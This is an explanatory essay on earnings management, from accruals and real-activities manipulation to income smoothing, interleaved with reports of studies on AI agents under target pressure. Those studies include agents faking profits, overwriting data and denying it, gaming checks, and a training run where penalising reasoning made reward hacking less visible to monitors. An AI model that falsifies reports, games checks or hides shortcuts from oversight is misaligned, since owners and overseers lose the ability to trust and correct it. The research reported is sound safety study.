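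The company made money in 2020 and 2021 and lost money in the next three years. Four models each did the job five times, so there are 20 reports for each year.

| Year | True result | Reports that were false |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Profit | 0 of 20 |
| 2021 | Profit | 0 of 20 |
| 2022 | Loss | 7 of 20 |
| 2023 | Loss | 10 of 20 |
| 2024 | Loss | 14 of 20 |

The models reported correctly in the profitable years, so they could do the arithmetic. In 31 of 60 loss-year cases, they reported profits that did not exist, and in 23 cases they also overwrote the company's raw data. When Lu and colleagues asked about the changes afterwards, three of the four models (all but GLM-4.5) denied making any, even when shown proof.

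False reports became more common as the losses continued, as we would expect if the threat of dismissal was driving them. But an agent that remembered faking the figures for 2022 might also have faked those for 2023 to keep its story consistent. Comparing good and bad years cannot show which explanation is right, because the threat applied in all five years. Testing loss years without the threat would show how much of the lying the threat caused. The models, which include Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, date from 2025 and are much less capable than the ones in CoffeeBench.

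### Forty tasks with a performance figure

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) covers many more situations. Its benchmark, ODCV-Bench, has 40 tasks, 19 of them in healthcare and drug trials and only four in finance. Each task ties the agent's performance to a metric that conflicts with a legal, ethical or safety rule. For example, an agent that schedules trucks can reach its delivery target only by cheating on the drivers' rest periods. The researchers deliberately left gaps in some of the automatic checks. Agents that misbehaved typically falsified records, altered data or changed the checks themselves.

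An AI judge scored every run from 0 to 5, and the researchers counted scores of 3 or more as violations. The violation rate ranged from 1.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 71.4 percent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and nine of the 12 models fell between 30 and 50 percent. In roughly nine out of ten cases, other AI judges agreed with the main one about whether a run was a violation.

Each task came in two versions. One gave the agent a target and left the rest to it, and the other ordered it to ensure the result. Averaged over the 12 models, the violation rate was 35 percent with the target alone and 42 percent with the order, so most of the misconduct did not need an order. In 75 of 470 matched pairs, the agent misbehaved only when given the order, but in 45 it misbehaved only when given the target alone. One model refused an order to bill for more expensive treatment than patients had received,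 calling it fraud, but did it under financial pressure and described it as maximising reimbursement.

Both versions contain a target, so ODCV-Bench can't show how often the same agents would have broken the rules without one.

### Raising the target and nothing else

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) used a benchmark called EconSafeBench to compare agents whose performance target became harder every ten periods with a matched group whose target stayed the same. The comparison used the longer tasks, in which an agent makes decisions over 30 periods and remembers the earlier ones. In one task, the agent managed investments under a limit on how much it could put into a risky asset. In another, it set wages, and by the last ten periods its cost benchmark was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320 yuan.

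| Average share of actions that broke the rule, eight models | Periods 1–10 | Periods 11–20 | Periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments, rising target | 0% | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| Wages, rising target | 0% | 0% | 43.8% |
| Either task, fixed target | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents in the fixed-target group had the same model, task, rule and memory but never broke the rule, so those factors alone do not explain the violations. Violations appeared once no lawful action could reach the target, rather than building up gradually as the pressure rose. In periods 11 to 20, the wage target was tougher than before but could apparently still be met lawfully, and no agent paid an illegal wage. In a third task, setting prices on an online platform, the rising target made no difference to seven of the eight models.

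Ling and colleagues also varied the source of pressure in tests of single decisions. Agents broke the rules in 18 percent of actions on average when they had only an objective to pursue, 25 percent when somebody else in the scenario, such as a manager or client, pushed for a violation, and 28 percent when the user asked for one. The order was reversed for the investment limit. Every model refused an explicit request to exceed the limit, but two exceeded it more than 90 percent of the time when they only had a return to reach.

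Most of these violations are actions rather than false reports. For example, an agent that pays less than the minimum wage may still record the wage accurately. The results therefore show that an unreachable target can lead agents to break a rule, but not that the same agents would lie in their accounts.

### Threats of elimination

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested how the threat of removal from a game affects AI agents. The agents chose internet memes, some of them abusive or false, to post in online communities, and earned points for popular ones. In one condition, an agent had to earn enough points to stay in the game. All ten models chose harmful memes more often in that condition, by 14.8 percentage points on average. The increase was present from the first round, before an agent had any losses to recover.

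Sakib and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the rule that eliminates agents with too few points. The size of the reward and the threatening tone of the instructions mattered less. Another of their tests makes it doubtful that the models were trying to save themselves. When three of the models advised a client instead of playing for themselves, they recommended harmful memes 9.1 percentage points more often and were more open about the harm in their stated reasoning. The risk to their own survival may have affected what the agents admitted more than what they chose.

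The researchers also reported that punishment did not deter the agents. Agents chose a harmful meme 63.3 percent of the time after the site had removed their post, compared with 34.5 percent after a round without a removal. This comparison is unfair because the models that choose harmful memes most often also have the most posts removed, so they would account for most of the choices behind the first figure even if removals did deter them. A better test would compare each model's choices after rounds with and without a removal.

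Pressure can also make agents check less carefully. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) had several customer-service agents pay compensation to the same customer, each within its own approval limit. Under stronger performance pressure, the agents made larger payments and checked the customer's payment history less often. Across both levels of pressure, their combined payments exceeded the company's cap in 47 of 60 runs. An agent that doesn't check the history may break the cap unintentionally.

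### Falling revenue in a simulated year

If business pressure in general makes agents dishonest, they should be more dishonest when business is bad. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 20 simulations of competing vending-machine businesses, each lasting a simulated year. The agents had to run their businesses profitably and could go bankrupt, but they had no sales target. The researchers classified 2,583 emails between the agents and labelled 12.6 percent as misaligned, a category that covers false claims, manipulation, threats and price-fixing. About two-thirds of the misaligned emails contained false claims.

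The study found no link between such misleading emails and a fall in an agent's revenue over the previous three days, but it could have missed a fairly large one in either direction. The estimated odds of sending one were 0.85 times as high for agents whose revenue had fallen as for other agents, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.28 to 2.45. For an email that would otherwise have a 12.6 percent chance of being misaligned, that interval corresponds to a chance of about 4 to 26 percent.

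Two other conditions were linked to misaligned emails. The odds of a misaligned email were 1.58 times as high when the sender was low on stock, and 1.65 times as high when the recipient had recently sent the agent a misaligned email. The link with low stock was weaker when other AI models classified the emails. An agent that is short of stock depends on the other firms, so it may have a reason to mislead them that an agent with falling sales lacks.

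Many of the false claims may also have been mistakes. The main classifier examined the reasoning behind 131 of them and found no stated intention to deceive. When an email contained claims the agent could have checked, the agent had checked all of them just before sending it in only 15.5 percent of cases. This resembles the behavior of the careless service agents more than that of the roasters.

The vending study is evidence against the broader idea that any financial trouble makes agents deceptive. It does not contradict CoffeeBench, because falling revenue is not the same as pressure to meet a target. A company whose sales have dropped can still be above the analysts' forecast. The agent also sent its emails to other traders, not to an owner who was judging its results.

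### Models in the role of finance chief

In some situations, language models seem more committed to honest accounts than people. In *On humans and AI*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues (2026) asked people and language models to play the chief financial officer (CFO) of a company that has been publishing biased figures. Investors know about the bias and correct for it. If the CFO starts reporting truthfully, investors may keep correcting for a while and be misled.

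Honest companies face this trap in Stein's model. The AI models preferred truthful reporting more strongly than people did and were less swayed by competing ethical considerations. They also followed an institution's ethical guidance more consistently, whereas people became more indecisive under pressure from management.

The models' answer was not clearly better. A sudden switch to the truth would mislead investors for a time, and a person who hesitates over that may be taking the problem more seriously. Bertomeu and colleagues also presented the choice explicitly as an ethical dilemma, whereas GPT-6 Astra had a numerical target, a set of accounting rules and a month of trading decisions, and nobody asked it whether a circular trade was right. A model could recommend honest reporting when asked and still game a target when the ethical question is only implicit in a task. Similarly, Li, Fung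 and colleagues report that many of their models condemned their own conduct when reviewing it separately.

### Why the results differ

Unreachable targets best explain the pattern. The financial manager could not turn a past loss into a profit, the wage-setting agent could not legally pay 2,200 yuan, and the targets in ODCV-Bench's tasks conflicted with a rule. The vending agents, by contrast, could always try to sell more. EconSafeBench provides the strongest evidence because its matched groups differ only in the target. A company that gives agents demanding but achievable targets should therefore expect less misconduct than most of these experiments found, although it may not know in advance which targets are achievable.

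Threats appear to strengthen the effect but not to be necessary for it. In EconSafeBench's single decisions, agents broke rules when given only an objective. Permissive wording may matter as much as a threat. Sugiura and colleagues told the roasters that profit and financial health were irrelevant to their evaluation, and one sentence to the contrary stopped the inflated trades. Lu and colleagues told the financial manager that it might not be fully monitored, which a human manager might reasonably take as a hint from the board that breaking rules would be tolerated.

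Models differ greatly, but they can't be sorted into honest and dishonest ones. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 never paid an illegal wage in EconSafeBench, but both broke the investment limit in at least 90 percent of actions once the return target was out of reach. Larger models are not reliably better or worse. When Li, Fung and colleagues compared a small and a large version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, the large one misbehaved in 11 cases where the small one did not, and the reverse happened in four. Of two Qwen3 models, the larger was worse in 11 cases and better in 14.

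Agents may also behave differently because they suspect a test, which could bias the results either way. An agent that recognises an ethics test may behave better than usual, while one that believes it is playing a game may treat a circular trade as a clever move that harms nobody. The CoffeeBench instructions describe the market as simulated and call the agent's profit a score. GPT-6 Astra proposed its swaps openly, which is consistent with believing it was playing a game, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the same description and refused on principle. Researchers could test for this effect by running the trade with instructions that present the firms as real.

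### Limits of the simulations

The coffee market has only two roasters, so an agent that wants a partner for a circular trade can ask only one rival, and the trade fails if that rival is honest. In a market with 50 roasters, an agent could keep asking until one accepted. The simulator also simplifies accounting by counting every delivered sale as revenue, while real accounting rules might not allow revenue from a trade without economic substance. Sugiura and colleagues therefore advise treating the inflated figures as evidence of what the agents attempted, not of what an auditor would accept.

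Violation rates depend heavily on which tasks researchers choose. A benchmark in which honest work always misses the target measures what agents do in that situation, so a rate of 40 percent there does not mean that 40 percent of business agents cheat. To estimate how often agents misreport in ordinary use, researchers would need to know both how often agents face unreachable targets and what they do when that happens.

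## What happens when one way of reaching the target is closed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made it riskier for managers to adjust their accounts, but it left their earnings targets in place. A manager who still has to meet a target may switch to another method or hide the old one better. AI agents can do the same when a developer forbids or penalises a shortcut.

### Changing the accounts or changing the business

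The lamp firm could turn its loss into a profit by lowering its estimate of bad debts, which changes only the accounts, or by offering a December discount, which changes the business. Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, defines manipulation of the business as a departure from normal operations by managers to mislead at least some people into thinking the company met its goals in the ordinary way. By that definition, the same discount would not be manipulation if the manager offered it to clear lamps that were going out of fashion.

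Managers can adjust accounting estimates after the year ends, while they have to change the business before then. A manager who relies on estimates alone may find in January that adjusting them won't cover the shortfall, when it is too late to increase that year's sales. But auditors and regulators are more likely to question an estimate than a pricing decision. Roychowdhury cites a 1996 review of SEC cases about overstated earnings, which listed none brought over pricing, production or spending decisions.

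Many executives say they would change how they run the business to meet an earnings target. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal (2005) surveyed and interviewed more than 400 of them. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, report that 80 percent of participants in that survey would cut spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet a target, and 55.3 percent would delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value. Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, reports that almost half would rather reject a profitable project than miss the analysts' forecast.

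The survey measured what executives said they would do rather than what they did. Executives can also admit to delaying a project without admitting to anything unlawful, so the survey is a poor guide to how many would adjust the accounts instead.

### Estimating discretionary accruals

To find out whether managers switch methods, researchers need a measure of each. For the accounts, most use some version of a regression that Jennifer Jones published in 1991:

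TA/A = k₁(1/A) + k₂(ΔREV/A) + k₃(PPE/A) + ε.

TA is the company's total accruals (profit minus operating cash flow). A is its assets at the end of the previous year, ΔREV is the change in revenue, and PPE is the value of its property, plant and equipment. Researchers estimate the three k's separately for each industry and year. Accruals usually rise with revenue, because customers owe more, and fall with equipment, because depreciation lowers profit without using cash. The remainder, ε, is the discretionary part.

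Cohen and colleagues used a modified version that estimates the k's in the same way, but subtracts the increase in money owed by customers from ΔREV when calculating a company's normal accruals. This treats growth in credit sales as suspect, because a manager can inflate profit by booking sales that customers have not paid for.

Suppose a company began the year with assets of $1,000 million, including equipment worth $500 million. Its revenue grew by $200 million, and customers owe it $80 million more than before. It reports a profit of $10 million and operating cash flow of $14 million, so its accruals are −$4 million. Let k₂ be 0.05 and k₃ be −0.06, close to the averages that Roychowdhury estimated in a similar regression. The k₁ term is almost zero for a company of this size. Normal accruals are then

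0.05 × (200 − 80) − 0.06 × 500 = −24,

or −$24 million. The actual accruals were $20 million higher, so the model attributes $20 million of profit to discretion and implies that the company would otherwise have lost $10 million.

If the credit sales were genuine, the modification adds an error. Without it, normal accruals would be −$20 million and discretionary accruals $16 million. Unusual events cause larger errors. Cohen and colleagues examined 12 companies whose discretionary accruals exceeded 15 percent of assets. More than half had large write-offs or restructuring charges, and the others had merger costs or rapid growth in inventory and money owed by customers, all of which can happen at an honest company.

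The model can also miss manipulation that is common across an industry. Because the regression compares companies with their peers, the average remainder in Jones's version is zero by construction. If every company in an industry inflated its accruals by the same share of assets, much of the inflation would look normal. The model's errors also tend to be related to performance, so comparing struggling companies with healthy ones is risky. One remedy is to subtract the discretionary accruals of a company in the same industry with a similar return on assets. Cohen and colleagues tried this and got results consistent with their main ones.

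The measure does pick up serious cases. All but one of the companies in the accounting scandals of 2000 and 2001 were in the top tenth for the size of their discretionary accruals.

### Traces of discounts, overproduction and spending cuts

Changing how the business operates leaves no false entry in the accounts, so Roychowdhury looked for unusual levels of cash flow, production costs and discretionary spending. Spending cuts are the simplest example. Research, advertising and staff training are recorded as expenses immediately, so cutting them raises this year's profit.

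Overproduction is less obvious. Suppose the lamp firm makes its own lamps, with $30,000 of fixed factory costs and $30 of materials per lamp. It sells 800 lamps no matter how many it makes.

| | 1,000 lamps made | 1,500 lamps made |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per lamp | $60 | $50 |
| Cost of the 800 lamps sold | $48,000 | $40,000 |
| Value of unsold lamps | $12,000 | $35,000 |
| Total production costs | $60,000 | $75,000 |

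Making the extra 500 lamps raises profit by $8,000, because the firm records some of the factory's fixed costs as part of the value of its unsold stock instead of as an expense. It also uses $15,000 of cash and leaves the firm with 700 lamps to sell instead of 200. To detect overproduction, Roychowdhury added the cost of goods sold to the change in stock. That total rises when a company overproduces but stays the same when a manager delays writing off old stock, so it distinguishes a change in what the company does from a change in how it reports its accounts.

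Discounts also raise production costs relative to sales, because each sale brings in less money. Discounts and overproduction both reduce cash flow, while spending cuts increase it, so you can't tell from cash flow alone whether a company is doing all three.

Roychowdhury estimated normal levels of cash flow, production and spending for each industry and year. The estimates for cash flow and production used a company's sales and recent changes in sales. The estimates for spending used the previous year's sales instead, because ordinary spending would look low beside this year's sales if managers had inflated them.

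The sample had 21,758 company-years from 1987 to 2001. The 503 suspect company-years were those in which the company reported a profit of less than 0.5 percent of its assets.

| Average, as a share of assets | Suspects | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Discretionary spending | 36.6% | 44.2% |
| Production costs | 99.0% | 97.1% |

The difference in production costs could easily be due to chance, and none of these averages is adjusted for sales. After using the models to adjust for sales, Roychowdhury found evidence of all three methods among the suspect companies. This may explain why Dechow, Richardson and Tuna did not find unusual accruals specific to companies just above zero.

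The patterns could also have an innocent explanation, because companies with tiny profits are often in trouble and have good reasons to discount their goods and cut spending. The suspects' shares were worth 1.6 times the company's book value on average, compared with 2.75 times for the others, so investors expected less growth from them. Roychowdhury tested this explanation in several ways and judged that earnings management fitted the results better. The patterns were also weaker where sophisticated investors were present, as we would expect if those investors can recognize when a cut harms the company. The evidence for companies that just met analysts' forecasts was less robust.

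### After Sarbanes-Oxley

Cohen and colleagues measured discretionary accruals and real activities management at 8,157 American companies from 1987 to 2005. Discretionary accruals grew until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, peaking in 2000 and 2001, and then fell. Real activities management had been declining before the Act and rose after it. Companies that had just reached zero profit, last year's profit or the analysts' forecast also relied less on accruals and more on real activities management after the Act than similar companies had before.

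Cohen and colleagues concluded that companies had switched to methods that cost shareholders more but are harder to detect. They did not attribute the switch to the Act alone, because the scandals had also brought bad publicity and prosecutions.

The size of the switch is open to doubt. Most of the researchers' tests used the absolute value of discretionary accruals, which counts a large write-off the same as a large exaggeration of profit. This measure averaged 11 percent of assets, but random numbers with the same spread as the discretionary accruals averaged 17 percent, so its level is weak evidence of manipulation and only its changes are informative. The stock market crash and recession around 2001 would also have caused many honest write-offs. But write-offs lower profit, and accruals that raised profit contributed twice as much to the peak as accruals that lowered it, which supports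 the researchers' interpretation.

The measure of real activities management is harder to interpret. Its combined score adds up unusual levels of cash flow, production costs and discretionary spending, so higher production costs from overproduction can offset lower spending from budget cuts. The combined score was also unusually high in 2000 and 2001, before the Act. The separate measures are more useful. After the Act, production costs were unusually high and discretionary spending was unusually low, as they would be if managers were overproducing and cutting budgets.

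Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020) repeated the analysis in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?* Their results supported many of the original conclusions, but the two trends depended on some choices in the research design. They also found that companies traded one method for the other less after the Act than before it, and warned against assuming that the two are always substitutes.

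### Choosing the cheaper method

Amy Zang tested a more general version of the idea in a 2006 draft and a paper published in 2012. Zang found that managers trade the two methods against each other according to their relative costs. Changes to the business come earlier in the financial year, and managers adjust their accruals once they know how much those changes have achieved. This evidence doesn't depend on a single law, but it relies on the same kinds of estimates and shares their errors.

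To see what such a trade implies in the threshold model, suppose a manager can close *a* points of a gap by adjusting the accounts and the other *b* points by changing the business. The costs are (*c*/2)*a*² and (*d*/2)*b*², and the reward for reaching the target is 8, as before. The total cost is lowest when the two methods have the same marginal cost, so *ca* = *db*.

If d is 3 and c is 1, the manager closes three-quarters of any gap through the accounts. If stricter audits raise c to 9, that share falls to a quarter.

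| Points short of target | Accounts cheap to adjust (c = 1) | Accounts costly to adjust (c = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 accounts, 0.25 business | 0.25 accounts, 0.75 business |
| 2 | 1.5 accounts, 0.5 business | 0.5 accounts, 1.5 business |
| 3 | 2.25 accounts, 0.75 business | Misses the target |
| 4 | 3 accounts, 1 business | Misses the target |

Under stricter audits, the managers who are one or two points short change the business three times as much as before, while those three or four points short give up because the reward is now too small to make reaching the target worthwhile. Total changes to the business fall slightly, from 2.5 points to 2.25. If the reward were 32 instead of 8, all four managers would still reach the target, and total changes to the business would rise to 7.5 points. Closing one route is therefore most likely to push people into another when the reward for reaching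 the target is large.

### What it costs to meet forecasts

Terry studied the costs of the permitted route, cutting spending, in data on about 1,500 large American companies from 1990 to 2018. At companies that just met analysts' forecasts, research spending grew 4.4 percentage points more slowly than at companies that just missed, and selling and administrative spending grew 3.5 points more slowly. Growth in spending on buildings and equipment did not clearly differ. Accounting rules spread the cost of a building over many years, so cutting it does little for this year's profit. The pattern is therefore what we would expect if managers cut where it helps that profit most.

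Terry also found that growth in patents over the following four years was 23 percent lower at companies that had just met the forecast. Patents don't count toward the profit target, so managers have no reason to disguise them. The lower growth therefore suggests that these companies really cut research rather than relabeling it as something else.

Terry says explicitly that these comparisons do not show the effect of meeting a forecast. Managers partly choose whether to meet it, and stronger companies can more easily withstand the cuts needed to do so. Shore's *Living up to Analyst Expectations* (2023) has better evidence of cause. Brokerage mergers changed which analysts covered a company, and therefore its forecast, for reasons unrelated to the company. Earnings moved one for one with the forecast. But they moved through accruals, so the result supports the claim that forecasts affect earnings,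 not that they reduce research.

Terry built a model to estimate the cost for the whole economy. In the model, managers like research for its prestige and would spend too much on it, so boards use profit targets to restrain them. This raises the value of the average company by about 1 percent. But other companies also learn from research, so when one company cuts it, the economy loses more than that company does. The estimated loss is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year, or roughly a quarter of a percent of output over five years.

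That estimate depends on Terry's model, which fits some of the data poorly. The model produces a correlation of 0.67 between growth in sales and growth in research, compared with 0.17 among real companies. The direction of the estimate is therefore more credible than its exact size. In the model, results also bunch more when managers know more about their profits than analysts do, even if the cuts to research are no larger, which is a reason not to judge the damage by the amount of bunching.

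### A penalty on written reasoning

An AI developer can also close a route, sometimes by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

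Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shows that the 61 percent drop was in how often words related to hacking appeared in the model's reasoning. Over the same period, features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26 percent more common. Anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the work was getting worse.

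Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and their number grew by the same 26 percent. The shares above would then give these counts:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On these figures, the shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth, while hacking-related words fell by 61 percent. The model may have used fewer of these words per shortcut, or the words may often have appeared in attempts that contained no shortcut.

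Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The comparison doesn't show whether the penalty also increased reward hacking, which can rise during ordinary training too. The run did not contribute to any model that Google released, and it was small, so the percentages may not apply to larger runs.

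A model can learn to stop mentioning shortcuts without intending to hide them. If two attempts take the same shortcut and the penalty lowers the score of only the one that mentions it, training will make attempts that don't mention it more common. Similarly, if a company punished managers whose emails discuss adjusting the accounts, managers would stop writing those emails but might keep adjusting the accounts.

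### Less visible or more expensive

A measured fall in the forbidden behaviour can therefore mean that it has become harder to detect, or that a permitted but expensive behaviour has replaced it.

| Study | What became riskier or costlier | What increased | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Adjusting the accounts | Overproduction and spending cuts | Permitted but costly |
| Zang | Either method | The cheaper method | Permitted but costly, if accounts are harder to adjust |
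| Google | Mentioning a shortcut | Shortcuts without a mention | Less visible |
| Sugiura and colleagues | Inflated circular trades | Sales of real coffee below cost | Permitted but costly |

Roychowdhury and Terry document the costly behaviour but not a move toward it, because their comparisons do not involve closing another route.

The companies' switch partly fits both outcomes. Their accounts record cancelled research projects truthfully, but outsiders can't see why the managers cancelled them, and the missing patents may take years to show. The loss was much easier to see in CoffeeBench, where agents that Sugiura and colleagues had warned about an audit reported the losses from their cheap sales in the same month as the sales. An owner who reads those accounts can change the target, but one who reads only the reasoning of a model like Google's would have less information than before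 the penalty.

The coffee agents also had little reason to avoid the expensive method, because they were evaluated only on revenue. Managers who cut research are in a similar position if they expect to leave before the damage appears. Experimenters could test whether cost restrains agents by repeating the audit warning and adding a limit on losses. If the agents then missed the revenue target and said so, the warning would have stopped the circular trades without leading to a different kind of harm.

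## Moving results between periods to look steady

The methods described so far raise this year's profit. A manager who looks further ahead may prefer to lower it and save the difference for a weaker year. Smoothing means moving profit from good periods to bad ones so that reported results look steady.

### A reserve for a bad year

A firm might have a profit target of 100 every year and true profits of 120, 80 and 100. In the first year, its manager overestimates a future cost, such as bad debts, by 20 and reports a profit of 100. In the second year, the manager reverses the overestimate, which raises reported profit from 80 to 100.

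| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True profit | 120 | 80 | 100 | 300 |
| Moved by the reserve | −20 | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| Reported profit | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Left in the reserve | 20 | 0 | 0 | |

The reports add up to the true total but hide a one-third fall from the first year to the second. Levitt called this "cookie jar" accounting in his 1998 speech.

If the second year's true profit is only 50, releasing the whole reserve raises reported profit to 70, which misses the target just as 50 would. The manager may do better to take extra losses at once, for example by writing off 30 of stock that the firm could probably still sell.

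| True profit of 50 in year 2 | Release the reserve | Take extra losses |
|---|---|---|
| Reported profit in year 2 | 70 | 20 |
| Left in the reserve | 0 | 50 |
| True profit needed to report 100 in year 3 | 100 | 50 |

A manager rewarded only for reaching the target loses nothing by taking this bath, just like a manager whose results are below a bonus floor. The manager could instead move 30 from the third year into the second to reach 100, but the third year would then start 30 behind.

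Kirschenheiter and Melumad (2002), in *Can 'Big Bath' and Earnings Smoothing Coexist as Equilibrium Financial Reporting Strategies?*, found a similar pattern in a model without a fixed target. When the news is bad enough, the manager under-reports profit as much as possible. When it is good, the manager smooths profit, and holds back more as the news gets better. Tucker and Zarowin (2005), in *Does Income Smoothing Improve Earnings Informativeness?*, explain that investors in this model use the level of profit to estimate future cash flow, and trust that estimate less when profit fluctuates. Investors therefore put little trust in a terrible result, so extra losses lower the share price less than they would in a normal year. The pattern holds even if investors correctly infer what the manager is doing. As with Healy's bonus plans, it is less certain that real managers behave this way.

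### Why managers want steady results

Managers have reasons to smooth profits even without a target. Brett Trueman and Sheridan Titman argued in 1988 that steady profits make a company look less risky, so it can borrow more cheaply and get better terms from suppliers and customers. If a firm needs 85 a year to cover its debts, a lender might worry on seeing profits of 120, 80 and 100, but would not have that worry if the same business reported 100 every year.

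Another reason is job security. Fudenberg and Tirole (1995), in *A Theory of Income and Dividend Smoothing Based on Incumbency Rents*, assume that managers want to keep their positions and that the people judging their prospects give recent results more weight than old ones. Suppose a company's owners give the latest year twice the weight of the year before, and dismiss a manager whose weighted average is below 95. A manager who honestly reports 120 and then 80 averages (120 + 2 × 80)/3, or about 93, and loses the job. The manager could keep it by moving 20 from the first year to the second, which counts for more, and reporting 100 in both. With equal weights, both pairs of reports would average 100 and smoothing would gain nothing.

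These motives seem strong in practice, since many executives in Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal's survey said they would give up some value for steady profits.

### Targets that rise after a good year

Smoothing becomes more attractive if a good result raises the next target. Suppose profits over three years are 120, 80 and 100, and each year's target is the highest profit reported so far, starting at 100. A manager who reports these profits honestly meets only the first target, because the target then rises to 120. If the target had stayed at 100, the manager would have met two of the three. A manager who smooths the profits and reports 100 every year meets all three targets under either rule.

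People who expect good results to raise their next target may also do less work, which is called the ratchet effect. A sale that nobody tries to make may be lost for good, whereas a reserve only moves profit to another year. *Target ratcheting and effort reduction* (Bouwens and Kroos, 2011) studied retail store managers whose sales targets depended on the previous year's sales. Managers who were doing well after three quarters reduced their sales activity in the fourth, and those who did were more likely to beat the next year's target. Luck could explain part of this, because a store with an unusually good start will often have a weaker finish, which leads to an easier target.

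Trust seems to matter too. SF Magazine's *Reversing the Ratchet Effect* gives the example of two employees who have reached 10 percent profitability by the third quarter against a target of 8 percent. The one who fears a higher target finishes the year at 8.7 percent, while the one who trusts the boss not to raise it finishes at 10.2 percent.

The same incentive can affect a whole company. In Acharya and Lambrecht's *A Theory of Income Smoothing When Insiders Know More Than Outsiders* (2015), managers report the income that shareholders expect, and produce too little so that shareholders won't expect more next time. The problem is worse when managers own less of the company. According to Acharya and Lambrecht, good independent auditing reduces it, because shareholders then rely less on guesses about the company's true income.

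Researchers disagree about how common the ratchet effect is. According to LSE Accounting, the survey that found few bonus targets set at a small loss also found that companies are cautious about raising targets and often lower them for good managers who miss. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study of senior managers, uses a mathematical model to show that earlier tests could find the effect where none existed. It proposes testing instead whether good results make managers feel that their next target is harder.

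### Smoothing in 31 countries

Leuz, Nanda and Wysocki (2003), in *Earnings management and investor protection*, compared smoothing at 8,616 companies in 31 countries during the 1990s. They used two measures that have since become standard:

- **Variability ratio:** the standard deviation of a company's operating profit divided by that of its operating cash flow. A low ratio suggests smoothing.
- **Accrual correlation:** the correlation between changes in accruals and changes in operating cash flow. A value close to −1 suggests smoothing.

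In the opening example, reported profit never varies, so the ratio is 0. If cash flow equals true profit, accruals go from −20 to +20 to 0. They rise by 40 when cash flow falls by 40, and fall by 20 when cash flow rises by 20, so the correlation is −1.

Accruals in honest accounts also offset swings in cash flow, as they did at the lamp firm, so the measures are more useful for comparing groups of companies than for judging a single company.

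| Country | Variability ratio | Accrual correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 0.345 | −0.921 |
| Germany | 0.510 | −0.867 |
| Japan | 0.560 | −0.905 |
| United Kingdom | 0.574 | −0.807 |
| United States | 0.765 | −0.740 |

Leuz and colleagues scored each country by combining its ranks on these measures and two others, the size of accruals and the ratio of small profits to small losses. A higher score means more earnings management. Countries with large stock markets, strong shareholder rights and effective courts averaged 10.1. Countries with effective courts but weaker shareholder rights averaged 16.1, and those with weak courts averaged 20.6.

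Leuz and colleagues argue that insiders, meaning controlling owners and managers, who take private benefits from a company need to hide its true performance to keep outsiders from intervening. Where the law protects outsiders well, insiders can take less and have less to hide. The researchers acknowledge that stronger protection could also lead insiders to hide more, because the penalties for what they do take are harsher. In their data, the first effect was larger.

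Countries differ in many other ways, including their accounting rules. *Earnings Management and Cross Listing* partly tests whether those rules explain the pattern by examining foreign companies that also list their shares in the United States and restate their earnings under American rules. The restated earnings still showed more smoothing than those of American companies, so differences in the written rules are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

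### Hiding information or conveying it

Leuz and colleagues treat smoothing as concealment, but it can also make reports more useful. If the 120 and the 80 in the opening example were both flukes, 100 was the best guide to the firm's future, and the manager who reported it helped investors.

A firm in decline might have true profits of 120, 100, 80 and 60 over four years. Its manager can save 20 from the first year and release it in the third, so that the firm reports 100 in each of the first three years, just as the other firm does. Investors discover the decline only in the fourth year, when reported profit drops to 60.

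Tucker and Zarowin cite Ronen and Sadan's (1981) argument that only companies with good prospects smooth their earnings, because borrowing from future profits would be disastrous for a weak company. But the declining firm in this example only used profit it had saved, without borrowing any from future years.

Tucker and Zarowin (2006) tested which effect is stronger among American companies. They estimated what each company's profit would have been without discretionary accruals, then measured how far changes in those accruals offset changes in the estimate. In 17,019 company-years from 1993 to 2000, share prices at companies that smoothed more were better predictors of earnings over the next three years. They should have been worse predictors if smoothing mainly hid information. Takasu and Nakano (2012), in *What Do Smoothed Earnings Tell Us about the Future?*, also found that smoothing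 conveys information.

When Tucker and Zarowin controlled for company size, growth, the variability of future earnings, and attention from analysts and large investors, the estimated effect fell by about 60 percent and was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

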